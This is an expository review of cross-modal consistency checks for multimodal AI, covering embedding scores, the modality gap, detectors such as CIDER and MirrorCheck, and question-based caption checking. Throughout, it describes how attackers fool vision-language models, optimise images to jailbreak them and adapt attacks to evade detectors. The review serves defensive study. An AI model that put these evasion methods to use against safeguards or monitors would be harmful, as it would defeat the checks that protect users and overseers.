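# Cross-modal consistency checking in multimodal AI: alignment tests, reconstruction tests and their limits under attack

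## What a cross-modal consistency check compares, and what it can show

A multimodal AI system takes in or produces more than one kind of data, or modality, such as images, text, sound or the laser-measured points (LiDAR) that a self-driving car uses to judge distance. A cross-modal consistency check flags an input or an output when two representations of the same content disagree. Researchers have proposed such checks to detect manipulated inputs and news posts that pair a real photograph with the wrong story. Part of the appeal is that the check only needs two things that should match, so it does not have to recognise any particular attack.

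An attacker can change the pixels in a photograph of a dog by amounts too small for a person to notice, so that a captioning model, which takes an image and returns a sentence about it, outputs "a man in a prison cell". Anyone who saw the photograph and caption together would spot the error, but a consistency check has to detect it without a person. One way is to compute how well the caption matches the photograph. Another is to give the caption to a text-to-image model, which generates a picture from a written description, and compare that picture with the photograph. In this example, the generated picture shows a man behind bars instead of a dog. This second method is called a reconstruction check because it rebuilds the input from the output. *MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) bases its detector on this method.

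The attacker's change to the photograph is an adversarial perturbation, a small change to an input chosen to make a model err. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the altered input as *x* + *δ* and require the size of *δ* to stay below a budget *ε*. Under the most common measure of size, no pixel value changes by more than *ε*. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the answer the attacker chose.

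Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones, though how much harder depends on the model. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked four openly available vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text. The attacker had full access to the part of the model that processes images, and altered only the image. In one case, the attack made a model describe a photograph of a military tank as "an ambulance". Across models and attack budgets, targeted attacks succeeded in 1.6% to 47% of cases and untargeted ones in at least 93%. Closed commercial models are also vulnerable. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, report targeted success rates of up to 97% across GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and up to 93% when the attacker never queried the target model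 while preparing the image.

### Two representations, a comparison and a threshold

Every consistency check uses a function to compare two representations of some content and a threshold to turn the result into a decision.

The representations are often embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, by which a model represents an input, so that similar inputs lie close together. The component that produces it is an encoder. A typical multimodal model, as Jain and colleagues describe it, has one encoder for each modality, a fusion step that combines what they produce, and a decoder that writes the answer. Developers can also train an image encoder and a text encoder together, so that a photograph of a dog and the words "a dog" land near each other. A number that says how well two items of different modalities match is an alignment score, and the usual choice is the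 cosine similarity of their embeddings *u* and *v*:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. Dividing by the product of their vector lengths leaves a score that depends only on their directions and runs from −1 to 1. With two-number embeddings, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25 = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0.

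A check can also use a separate language model to judge whether two captions describe the same content, which gives a yes or no instead of a score. Zini and colleagues used this method to decide whether their attacks had worked.

When a check produces a score *S*, it flags the input if *S* falls below a threshold *τ*. Raising *τ* flags more attacked inputs but also more clean ones. The true positive rate is the share of attacked inputs that the check flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Plotting one rate against the other for every possible *τ* gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Fares and colleagues pick the point on that curve where the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by the most. This rule is common and convenient, but it gives equal weight to a percentage point of missed attacks and a percentage point of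 false alarms, which makes little sense when attacks are rare.

A better threshold cannot remove all false alarms, because multimodal models can give different answers when they receive the same information as text and as an image, even with no attacker involved. *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (2026) collects reports of this in vision-language models, in models that also handle other modalities, and in work with complex documents. A check that relies on such a model detects these disagreements as well as any caused by an attacker.

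### Three questions that a check may be answering

The same machinery serves quite different purposes, and a good result for one says little about the others.

A consistency check can compare two inputs, such as a photograph and its headline, or a voice and the lips on the screen. Both come from outside the system, and either could be false. A check can also compare the output with the input, as with the dog and the prison cell. The system produced one of those two items itself, so a mismatch points to an error by the model, whether or not an attacker provoked it. Sometimes people also want to know whether the content is true. Suppose the dog's photograph, unaltered, appears above the headline "Stray dog attacks child in park". The photograph and headline agree well enough, and a captioning model will describe the photograph correctly, but neither fact helps establish whether a dog attacked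 anyone.

Research on misinformation shows that image and text can agree without being true. One well-studied kind of deception does leave a mismatch. The *NewsCLIPpings* dataset, described in *MiD-VLM* (2026), consists of authentic images paired with authentic captions in misleading combinations. But a model that compares embeddings may still rate an authentic image and a persuasive false caption as coherent (*Fact or Fake?*, 2026), and text and image can also agree while jointly misrepresenting the event (*MOMENTA*, 2026). In *Beyond Artificial Misalignment*, Shen and Wang (2025) argue that real manipulators typically keep image and text consistent, whereas the usual test datasets break the match artificially and so create anomalies that are easy to detect. If they are right, scores on those datasets overstate how well detectors that look for mismatch handle real manipulation.

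A mismatch between picture and text doesn't prove that a post is false either. Many online posts carry a picture that has little to do with the text, and *Modality Interactive Mixture-of-Experts for Fake News Detection* (2025) observes that such posts can be truthful. Deciding what is true takes evidence from outside the post, and *Fact or Fake?* describes a recent shift towards systems that retrieve such evidence and check the claim against it.

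### What the attacker controls and knows

Agreement between two items is evidence of honesty because a liar who can alter only one of them will usually leave it contradicting the other. That evidence is only as strong as the assumption that the two would not fail together.

A channel is one route by which data reaches the system. Two cameras on a car are two channels carrying the same modality. Someone who uploads a video supplies both its picture and its soundtrack, so two modalities need not come from two independent sources. A single-channel attacker can alter only one of the channels compared, while a multi-channel attacker can alter two or more and make their false content agree. With three or more channels, the intact ones may be able to outvote a corrupted one, depending on how many remain trustworthy.

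Yeon, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*, consider attackers who split a malicious request across text and image so that a filter on either one alone misses it. They conclude that a defence should examine how the modalities fit together. This is a good argument against inspecting each input separately, but these attackers control both inputs and may be able to make them fit. Hardening one channel is not an easy alternative, because training a model against attacks on a single channel can weaken it against attacks on the others, according to a finding cited in the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026).

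In the dog example, the photograph is the only outside channel and the system derives everything else from it, so the check needs models that do not fail together. Suppose the check measures the match between photograph and caption with the same image encoder that the attacker fooled. That encoder represents the altered photograph as a man in a prison cell, so the false caption gets a high score. Jain and colleagues list attacks built to produce such false matches in a shared embedding space as adversarial illusions. Redrawing the image does not solve the problem if the same encoder then compares the drawing with the photograph. In one *MirrorCheck* experiment, detection accuracy was 0.37 with one encoder and between 0.87 and 0.92 with four others. *MirrorCheck* warns against relying on a single encoder that the attacker may have used to make the image.

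*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) describes a contrasting case, in which someone impersonated a Ferrari executive. The impersonator supplied the voice and the story, but the recipient stopped the attempt by asking about something that he and the real executive would both have known, which the impersonator could not answer.

A threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. Researchers call an attack white-box when the attacker has full access to the target model, black-box when the attacker sees only its answers, and gray-box in between. An attacker may know every parameter of the captioning model without knowing that anything checks its captions. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence, so the attacker here needs an image that produces the false caption and also scores above *τ*. A high detection rate against attackers who ignored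 the check gives no assurance about attackers who try to evade it. Evaluations often omit adaptive attacks, at least in a neighbouring field. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors that look for hijacked AI agents in records of the tools they used, and found that only one had included adaptive attackers.

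### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose a check has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%, and it processes 1,000,000 inputs, of which 1 in 1,000 is an attack. It flags 950 of the 1,000 attacks and 49,950 of the 999,000 clean inputs. About 1.9% of its 50,900 alarms are real attacks.

The share of alarms that are real is the check's precision. With *π* for the share of inputs that are attacks, and TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates, it is

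$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

Holding the true positive rate at 95% and varying the rest gives the following precisions.

| Share of inputs attacked | FPR 5% | FPR 1% | FPR 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 16% | 49% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 8.7% | 49% |

Laboratory tests roughly match the top row. Fares and colleagues, for instance, used 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images in each experiment. The lowest false positive rate they list for the basic version of their detector is 7.5%, with a true positive rate of 92.5%. At those rates, if one input in 1,000 were an attack, about 1.2% of alarms would be real.

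The same problem arises outside multimodal systems. Stefan Axelsson made the argument about network intrusion detection in 2000, and Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that most machine-learning detectors still had false positive rates of around 1 in 100, and that rates of 1 in 1,000 were rare. Abbasi and colleagues measured the effect on their agent detectors. One had an area under the ROC curve of 0.879, meaning that it would score a random attack above a random clean case about 88% of the time. When attacks made up 2% of cases, its precision was 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. Changing only the proportion of clean cases that resembled attacks moved its precision between 0.039 and 0.117. Consistency checks are likely to have a similar problem, since ironic captions and loosely chosen stock photographs are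 clean inputs that look like mismatches.

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) advises researchers to report precision and to discuss false positives in relation to the base rate. It also warns that precision is misleading when a test set contains too many attacks.

A check with low precision can still be useful. Ho and colleagues note that a telephone call to confirm a large transfer may justify many false alarms, but blocking routine calls would not. They also suggest running checks only for high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of the traffic.

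If attacks leave a mismatch, passing the check is also evidence that an input is clean. In the example, 949,050 clean inputs and 50 attacks pass, so the chance that a given input is an attack falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 19,000. If all 1,000 attackers know of the check and can satisfy it, about 1 in 950 passing inputs is an attack, slightly more than the original 1 in 1,000, and all 49,950 alarms are false.

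## Scoring an image and a text in a shared embedding space

The meaning of the cosine similarity between a photograph and its caption depends on how the developers trained the encoders. The usual starting point is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a pair of encoders that OpenAI released in 2021.

### How contrastive training produces a score

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images and their accompanying text from the web for *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They first tried to train a model to predict the exact words beside each image, but it learned slowly because people write many different things next to similar pictures. They then trained a model on the easier task of matching each image in a batch to its text.

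A batch of *N* pairs contains *N* × *N* possible pairings, and only *N* of them are real. Training raises the cosine similarity of the real pairings and lowers that of the other *N*² − *N*. Write *u*ᵢ for the embedding of image *i* and *v*ⱼ for the embedding of text *j*, both scaled to length 1 so that their product is the cosine. The loss for matching images to texts is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot v_i/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(u_i\cdot v_j/T)}$$

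The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right text among all the texts in the batch. A second loss does the same for matching an image to each text, and CLIP minimises the average of the two. The temperature *T* controls how much a small difference in cosine affects the probabilities. CLIP learned *T* during training, and its final value was 1/100.

This loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score in the batch would not change it. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs. Suppose a photograph scores 0.30 with its own caption and 0.10 with each of the other 32,767. Dividing the difference of 0.20 by 1/100 gives 20, so the right caption gets *e*²⁰, or about 485 million, times the weight of each wrong one, and its probability is above 99.99%. The loss is then close to zero, and training does almost nothing to raise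 the score of 0.30.

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned the cosine into a measure of how well a caption describes an image. For an image embedding *u* and a caption embedding *v*,

$$\text{CLIPScore}(u,v)=2.5\times\max(\cos(u,v),\,0)$$

They never observed a negative cosine, and the values generally ran from about 0 to about 0.4. Multiplying by 2.5 stretches that range to roughly 0 to 1, although the formula allows scores up to 2.5, as *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) points out.

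Earlier measures of caption quality compared a new caption with several reference captions that people had written for the same image. CLIPScore needs only the image and the caption, which is all that a consistency check usually has. On 17,000 expert ratings, its rank correlation with human judges was 0.512, slightly higher than the 0.501 of the best measure that used reference captions. Hessel and colleagues also tested it on 250 personal photographs that had never been posted online, to make sure that the result did not depend on images in CLIP's training data. CLIPScore tracked human judgments on those too.

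CLIPScore is good at detecting captions that belong to a different image. Given two captions written by people, one correct and one wrong, it scored the correct one higher 99.3% of the time. In a harder test on 32,000 images, the wrong caption differed from the right one by a single noun phrase, such as "bicycle" in place of "motorcycle". CLIPScore scored the right caption higher 87.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did less well on news captions, which depend on knowledge of the context, and this is a drawback for checking news posts.

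These tests are easier than consistency checking in one respect. They compare the scores of two captions for the same image, so anything about the image that raises or lowers all its scores cancels out. A consistency check has only one caption, and its score must be judged against a threshold.

### Why a true caption scores only about 0.3

Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, measured scores for ImageBind, a model that places images, text, sound and other kinds of data in one embedding space. The average cosine was 0.29 between photographs and their correct labels and 0.09 between photographs and randomly chosen labels, with a standard deviation of about 0.05 in both cases. If the scores follow a bell curve, a threshold of 0.19 would put only about 2% of each group on the wrong side. A gross mismatch is therefore fairly easy to spot, even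 though genuine pairs score low. But a cosine of 0.29 is an angle of 73 degrees, which seems strangely wide for two descriptions of the same thing.

The reason is that images and texts occupy separate regions of the space, which *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) named the modality gap. The paper embedded 5,000 photographs and their captions with CLIP, which places every embedding on a sphere of radius 1, and found that the centre of the images lay 0.82 from the centre of the texts. Photographs are closer to one another. The average cosine between two embeddings from CLIP's image encoder was 0.47, higher than the scores Hessel and colleagues generally saw between a photograph and its own caption.

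Liang and colleagues trace the gap to the state of the encoders before training. A deep network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone. In one untrained image network, the average cosine similarity between pairs of embeddings was 0.99. Each new set of random weights produces a cone pointing in a different direction, even when the inputs are identical, so an image encoder and a text encoder start out apart. Contrastive training then keeps them apart. Liang and colleagues shifted CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other by varying amounts, recomputed the loss, and concluded that the loss maintains a distance that depends on the temperature.

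Other researchers dispute parts of this account. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) describes a simulation without the factors that earlier work had blamed, including the separate starting cones. A gap remained after training, and the paper proposes calling it a contrastive gap. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other possible causes, including insufficient training, mismatched pairs in the training data, and an imbalance in how much information the images and their texts carry. It also notes that most of these explanations rest on experiments with few pairs.

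Developers can narrow the gap after training by shifting one set of embeddings towards the other, but experiments with two such methods found that this may make the model worse at its tasks. Liang and colleagues improved CLIP on some tasks by widening the gap. A consistency check therefore has to work despite the gap, with a threshold set for the particular encoder. Zhang and colleagues report average scores for correct labels of 0.29 with ImageBind, 0.14 with AudioCLIP (which handles images, text and sound) and 0.47 with Titan (a commercial embedding model from Amazon). A score of 0.30 would be typical for ImageBind, suspiciously high for AudioCLIP and low for Titan.

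### Word order and relations

Contrastive training also does little to make the encoders represent how the things in an image relate to each other. During training, a caption such as "a dog chases a child" is contrasted with thousands of captions about kitchens, trains and beaches, but rarely with "a child chases a dog". The encoders can therefore pick the right caption by detecting a dog and a child, without representing who is chasing whom.

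Two benchmarks from 2022 test for this. Winoground, by Thrush and colleagues, has 400 items, each with two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. A model has to match both captions to both images. The original CLIP did this on 8% of items, compared with about 17% for guessing and about 86% for people. ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, has over 50,000 cases. The wrong caption might swap the two objects in a relation or attach an adjective to the wrong object. CLIP chose correctly about 60% of the time on both relations and attributes, compared with 50% for guessing. Yuksekgonul and colleagues concluded that such models treat a caption much like an unordered bag of words.

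Together with the result on swapped nouns, this suggests that the score detects a wrong object more reliably than it detects a mistake about who did what to whom. The score will probably fall if someone posts a photograph of a motorcycle and calls it a bicycle, but it may barely move if someone posts a photograph of police officers carrying an injured protester and writes that protesters carried an injured officer. Some methods try to address this weakness by splitting the caption into separate questions about the image.

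### When a high score is the warning sign

In one kind of attack on vision-language models, a high score is suspicious, not a low one as in the earlier cases.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its safety training would otherwise lead it to refuse. An attacker can do this by optimising an image's pixels to make the model comply, then sending the image with a harmful question. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models*, reasoned that this optimisation puts some of the harmful request's content into the image. An ordinary photograph has little to do with a question about making a weapon, for example, but the optimised image would lie closer to the question.

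They tried this out with 40 harmful questions, five attacked images and five clean ones. For any given question, the attacked images nearly always scored higher than the clean ones. But scores also varied a great deal from one question to the next, so no single threshold separated the two groups well. Their detector, CIDER, gets round this by comparing each image with a cleaned-up copy of itself:

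1. It embeds the question and the image with the encoders of LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an openly available vision-language model, and computes their cosine similarity.
2. It runs the image through a denoiser, a model that removes fine noise step by step, for up to 350 steps. After every 50 steps it embeds the partly denoised image and computes the similarity with the question again.
3. It flags the image if the similarity has dropped by more than a threshold *τ* at any of these points.
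4. If it flags the image, the system refuses to answer. Otherwise the vision-language model receives the original image and question.

In symbols, with *q* for the embedding of the question, *u* for that of the original image and *u*ₖ for that of the image after *k* denoising steps, CIDER flags the input when

$$\cos(q,u)-\cos(q,u_k)>\tau\quad\text{for some }k$$

Denoising removes part of what the attacker added to an image, so the image's similarity to the text falls. A clean image paired with a harmful question has little similarity to begin with, so denoising can't lower it much. Xu and colleagues set the threshold *τ* so that 95% of clean images passed.

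With that threshold, CIDER detected 79.69% of 800 attacked pairs. It lowered the attack's success rate against LLaVA from 60% to zero, so the pairs it missed would evidently have failed anyway. Against MiniGPT-4, another open model, the success rate fell from 57% to 9%. CIDER also detected 81.37% of pairs built from a different collection of harmful questions, and 93.87% when the images came from a second optimisation method.

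The 800 pairs combine 160 questions with only a handful of attacked images, apparently the same five as in the pilot, so the result is more informative about variety in questions than about variety in images.

CIDER added about a second to each input, while the vision-language models themselves took between 5 and 37 seconds. Xu and colleagues compared it with Jailguard, which alters the input in several ways and checks whether the model's answers change. Jailguard took eight to nine times as long as the undefended model and detected between 32% and 94% of attacks, depending on the model it protected.

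The larger drawback is for ordinary users. On MM-Vet, a benchmark of everyday questions about images, models protected by CIDER scored about 30% lower overall. Scores fell most in recognition, knowledge and language generation, and only slightly in reading text, spatial awareness and mathematics. Xu and colleagues attribute the loss to CIDER's policy of refusing whenever it flags an image. CIDER passes on all other images unchanged, so refusals are the only obvious way it could lower the score. If so, it must be refusing far more than 5% of these ordinary requests.

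The way CIDER's threshold was set may explain this. The 5% false positive rate comes from clean images paired with unrelated harmful questions, but ordinary questions are usually about their images. "What breed is this dog?" is similar to a photograph of a dog, and denoising can remove the details that produce this similarity. The similarity would then drop in the same way as in an attack.

Xu and colleagues also tried having the model answer from the denoised image instead of refusing. This hardly affected ordinary performance but lost much of the protection, because denoising weakens the attacker's changes without removing them.

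CIDER defends only against optimised perturbations. An attacker can also write the harmful request into the picture as visible text, which denoising is unlikely to remove, and Xu and colleagues are uncertain how well CIDER works against other kinds of jailbreak. They also don't report a test against an attacker who knows about CIDER and looks for an image whose similarity to the text persists after denoising.

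### Images made to match a chosen text

In a jailbreak, the high similarity between image and question is a by-product, but in the attack that Zhang and colleagues call an adversarial illusion, high similarity is the goal. The attacker perturbs one input, such as a photograph, so that its embedding lies close to that of a text of the attacker's choice. Any system that relies on the embedding will then treat the photograph as if it showed what the text describes. This applies whether the system classifies images, searches for them or generates new ones, and the attacker does not need to know which.

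Zhang and colleagues mostly measured success by zero-shot classification, in which a system embeds an image and a list of labels and picks the label whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's. They chose the target labels at random and counted an attack as successful if the classifier picked the target. The table gives their results for ImageBind. The attacker could change each pixel by at most 16/255 of its full range, except in the third row, where the limit was 1/255.

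| Image and text compared | Average cosine | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph and its correct label | 0.29 | – |
| Photograph and a random label | 0.09 | – |
| Illusion with the smaller pixel limit | 0.57 | 93% |
| Illusion after 200 optimisation steps | 0.77 | 100% |
| Illusion after 7,500 optimisation steps | 0.96 | 100% |
| Illusion made without access to the encoder's workings | 0.26 | 98% |
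| The same, with no early stop | 0.37 | 98% |

A check that flags low scores would pass nearly all of these illusions, since most score higher with their false label than real photographs do with their true ones. Genuine pairs score low, so an attacker has plenty of room to exceed them.

That suggests flagging scores that are too high. Genuine pairs average 0.29 with a standard deviation of 0.05, so very few would exceed 0.5, and a limit there would catch most of the illusions in the third, fourth and fifth rows. But it would not reliably catch the attacks in the last two rows, where the average score is 0.26, slightly below that of a genuine pair. In those attacks, the attacker could submit images to ImageBind and see the embeddings it returned, but had no access to its parameters. The attack needed about 19,000 queries per image on average, and Zhang and colleagues stopped it as soon as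 the classifier picked the target label. A score of 0.26 is enough to fool the classifier because the target only has to beat the other labels, which score about 0.09.

An upper limit on the score would still restrict an attacker. Zhang and colleagues also passed the illusions to a model that generates pictures from ImageBind embeddings, and checked whether an image classifier recognised the target in each picture. Illusions that scored 0.26 almost never succeeded. After 100,000 queries, the average score rose to 0.37 and the picture matched the target in 38% of cases. With full access to the encoder, it matched in 64%. The weaker illusions, which are the hardest to detect by their score, therefore do less harm to some systems that use the embedding.

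Commercial models are also vulnerable to attack. Titan's workings are secret, so Zhang and colleagues first made illusions to fool openly available encoders, then refined them by querying Titan. The refined illusions fooled a Titan-based classifier 42% of the time and cost just over one dollar per image. Their average score was 0.42, compared with 0.47 for genuine pairs.

How well a second encoder can check the first depends on how closely the two are related. Illusions made against one version of OpenCLIP, an open counterpart of CLIP, fooled ImageBind in 100% of cases but AudioCLIP in only 1%. ImageBind builds on a CLIP model with the same architecture as that version, while AudioCLIP builds on one with a different architecture. When Zhang and colleagues optimised each image against OpenCLIP models of both architectures at once, the illusions fooled ImageBind in 100% of cases and AudioCLIP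 in 90%. The AudioCLIP result is for a partly trained version, and illusions did not transfer to the fully trained one. An encoder whose training has moved it far enough from CLIP may therefore provide a somewhat independent check.

### Compressing or altering the image

Illusions depend on small, precise changes to pixels, which a defender can try to disturb with JPEG compression, since it discards fine detail that people hardly notice. When Zhang and colleagues compressed each image before embedding it, the success rate of their illusions fell from 100% to 5% against ImageBind and to 27% against AudioCLIP.

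They then repeated the attack, this time accounting for the compression when preparing the image. The adapted illusions succeeded after compression in 88% of cases against ImageBind and 94% against AudioCLIP. Their scores were also lower, about 0.40 after compression in ImageBind, which puts them closer to genuine pairs and makes an upper limit on the score less useful.

The second defence compares an image with altered copies of itself and does not use the text. The defender makes six copies, each altered in one way (compressed, blurred, shifted, recoloured, mirrored or tilted), and computes the cosine similarity between the original's embedding and each copy's. The average for clean photographs was 0.88, because the encoder gives similar embeddings to a photograph of a dog and a slightly blurred copy of it. For the illusions, the average was 0.37, because the alterations disrupted the attacker's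 pixel pattern.

For the illusions adapted to JPEG compression, the average was 0.78. This adaptation also protected them against blurring, mirroring and the other alterations, which Zhang and colleagues had not adapted them to. They consider the defence beaten because the range of scores for these illusions overlaps with that for clean images. That is slightly too harsh, because the test still provides a weak signal. Assuming bell curves with the averages and standard deviations they report, it would rank a random adapted illusion as more suspicious than a random clean image about 80% of the time, compared with over 99% for the original illusions.

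### Rebuilding the image and taking a vote

Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Illusion*, replace compression with a generative model. Their best version uses a variational autoencoder, which turns an image into a compact code and rebuilds the image from it. The model has learned what natural images look like, so it tends to keep a recognisable dog and lose the attacker's fine pattern of pixels. Because the code contains some randomness, each run gives a slightly different image. The defence makes ten such versions, runs the rest of the system on each and takes the most common answer. This is meant to recover the answer that the clean image would have produced, and does not flag any images as attacked.

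They tested the defence on the illusions that Zhang and colleagues had released for ImageBind, using the same model to generate pictures from the embeddings. A classifier recognised the attacker's target in 62% of the generated pictures without the defence and in 0% with it.

JPEG compression also reduced it to 0% on these images, so the test does not show that the new method is better at stopping the attack. The new method was better at recovering the true content, which the classifier recognised in 43% of pictures generated from attacked images, against 25% with JPEG compression and 32% with the best of the other simple alterations. Clean images with no defence reached only 42%, because the picture generator is unreliable. Much of the gain comes from the vote, since a single pass through the autoencoder recovered the true content in 22% of cases.

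Akbarian and colleagues misdescribe one of their main results in their list of contributions, which gives the cosine similarity of attacked images "with the correct text labels" as 0.11 before the defence and 0.82 after it. In the results table, the undefended clean image scores exactly 1 in the same column, but no photograph scores close to 1 with a text in ImageBind, where genuine pairs average 0.29. The column must compare each image with the embedding of its own clean original, which is how their discussion of the table describes the 0.11. The 0.82 therefore means that the rebuilt image has an embedding close to that of the clean photograph. They do measure similarity to a text for the attacker's target label, and that score fell from 0.72 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of a clean image.

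The reported added computing time is under 2% of the whole process, but that figure covers the autoencoder. The method as described also has to run the rest of the system once for each of the ten versions, which would take far more computing time.

Akbarian and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker, who has the autoencoder and optimises the image through it. They counted an attack as successful if the image's cosine with the target reached 0.8 within 3,000 steps. Attacks generally reached 0.8 in fewer than 1,000 steps without the defence, but none succeeded with it, and most stayed below 0.19. An attacker doesn't need to reach 0.8, since undefended attacks began to work at an average of 0.52, but 0.19 is well below that too.

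Akbarian and colleagues attribute this result to the autoencoder disrupting the flow of gradients, which an attacker uses to find pixel changes that would raise the score. But Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argued in 2018 that defences of this sort give a false sense of security, because an attacker can often approximate the missing gradients or do without them. Zhang and colleagues' query-only attack uses no gradients, and their attack on JPEG compression used an approximation to get past a step that would otherwise have blocked it. Akbarian and colleagues do not report testing their defence against either kind of attack.

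### Many prompts instead of one

All these methods look at one similarity at a time. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) compare an image with 70 general prompts at once and look for unusual patterns in the scores. The prompts fall into seven groups: animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. An attacker who alters a photograph of a ship to match "dog" may give "dog" the highest score but still leave an unusual pattern in the other scores.

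The detector condenses the 70 scores and some related measurements into 43 numbers. Of these, 28 are statistics for the scores within each group, such as their average and spread. Others measure whether prompts with similar meanings get similar scores, how far the pattern of scores differs from that of clean images, and how much the pattern changes when the image is slightly shifted, blurred or changed in contrast. A small neural network, trained on clean and attacked images while CLIP stays unchanged, uses these numbers to judge whether an image has been attacked.

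Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested the detector on three image collections, three CLIP-style models and five kinds of attack on zero-shot classification. When they trained and tested it on the same kind of attack, the area under the ROC curve was between 91% and 99.95%. When they trained it on one kind and tested it on the other four, the area was between 90% and 99.8%. A much simpler detector that uses only the classifier's confidence in its top label did far worse on some collections, with 63% against 98% in one case. On Tiny-ImageNet, however, it beat the 43-number detector in several comparisons, with 99.5% against 91.7% in one.

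The measurements of stability under small changes helped most. In one test at a false positive rate of 5%, the detector caught 74% of attacks using little more than the group statistics, 88% with the stability measurements added and 93% with everything. The stability measurements also account for most of the extra time, because the system must embed three altered copies as well as the original. Like CIDER's denoising and Zhang and colleagues' six altered copies, they rely on an attacker's changes being more fragile than the real content of a photograph. The illusions adapted to JPEG compression show that an attacker can make those changes less fragile.

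The detector performs worse against attackers who take it into account. Its average area under the curve was 79.3% on one collection and 83.8% on another, while in ordinary tests on the same two collections it was never below 95%. Four detectors that rely on distances between embeddings averaged between 65% and 75% under the same conditions. Vashagh and Razavi-Far say only that the attack included "detector-aware optimization", which gives little idea of how hard the attacker tried, so a stronger attack might lower the figures further.

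## Checking a description claim by claim

Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector compares every image with the same 70 prompts, regardless of the caption. A check can instead split the caption into small claims and ask about each one using a visual question-answering (VQA) model, which answers questions about an image. It then combines the answers into a score.

Researchers developed most of these methods to measure how well text-to-image models follow their prompts, but the same procedure can test a caption against a photograph. *Learning How to Ask* (Diesendruck, Lin et al., 2024) used one of them to look for invented details in captions written by a vision-language model. For the dog photograph with the caption "a man in a prison cell", the questions would include "Is there a man?" and "Is this a prison cell?", and a working VQA model would answer no to both. The test checks only what the caption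 claims, not what it omits, so a caption with very little detail produces few questions and can pass them all.

### Turning a caption into questions

Given the caption "a red cube left of two blue balls", TIFA (Text-to-Image Faithfulness evaluation with question Answering; Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) first has a language model pick out the elements: cube, red, left of, two, blue and balls. For each element, the model writes one question whose answer should be yes ("Is the cube red?") and one whose answer should be the element itself ("What colour is the cube?"). Another language model then answers the questions from the caption alone, and TIFA discards any question on which the two models' answers differ. People reviewed 1,000 of the remaining questions and found 7 unreasonable.

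A VQA model answers the remaining questions from the image. With *N* questions, *a*ᵢ for the expected answer to question *i* and *â*ᵢ for the answer from the image, the score is the share that match:

$$\text{TIFA}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\hat a_i=a_i]$$

*Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes problems with using questions to check a caption. Some questions cover two claims at once, so a "no" to "Is there a blue motorcycle?" leaves it unclear whether the motorcycle or the colour is wrong. Others repeat each other, which gives one part of the caption too much weight. VQA models also contradict themselves, for example by answering that there is no motorcycle and then that the motorcycle is blue.

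Their method, DSG, has a language model break the caption into the smallest claims that can be true or false, write a yes/no question for each, and record which questions depend on which. If the answer to a question is no, the system skips every question that depends on it. The table shows how this might work for the cube and balls, assuming the VQA model makes no mistakes.

| Question | Depends on | Image: blue cube left of two red balls | Image: two blue balls, no cube |
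|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is there a cube? | – | yes | no |
| 2. Is the cube red? | 1 | no | skipped |
| 3. Are there balls? | – | yes | yes |
| 4. Are the balls blue? | 3 | no | yes |
| 5. Are there two balls? | 3 | yes | yes |
| 6. Is the cube left of the balls? | 1, 3 | yes | skipped |

The image with swapped colours scores 4 out of 6, and both failures are on colour questions. A CLIP-style similarity score might barely change, because "a blue cube left of two red balls" contains the same words as the caption and CLIP largely ignores their order. Even a drop from 0.30 to 0.27 would not show whether the colours, the count or the positions were wrong. Cho and colleagues note that a CLIPScore of 0.3 is rather low for a realistic image but high for pixel art, so the number is hard to interpret without knowing the style.

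A VQA model might well answer yes to "Is the cube red?" and "Is the cube left of the balls?" for the image without a cube. That image would then score 5 out of 6, better than the one with swapped colours. Skipping those two questions and counting them as failures lowers the score to 3 out of 6.

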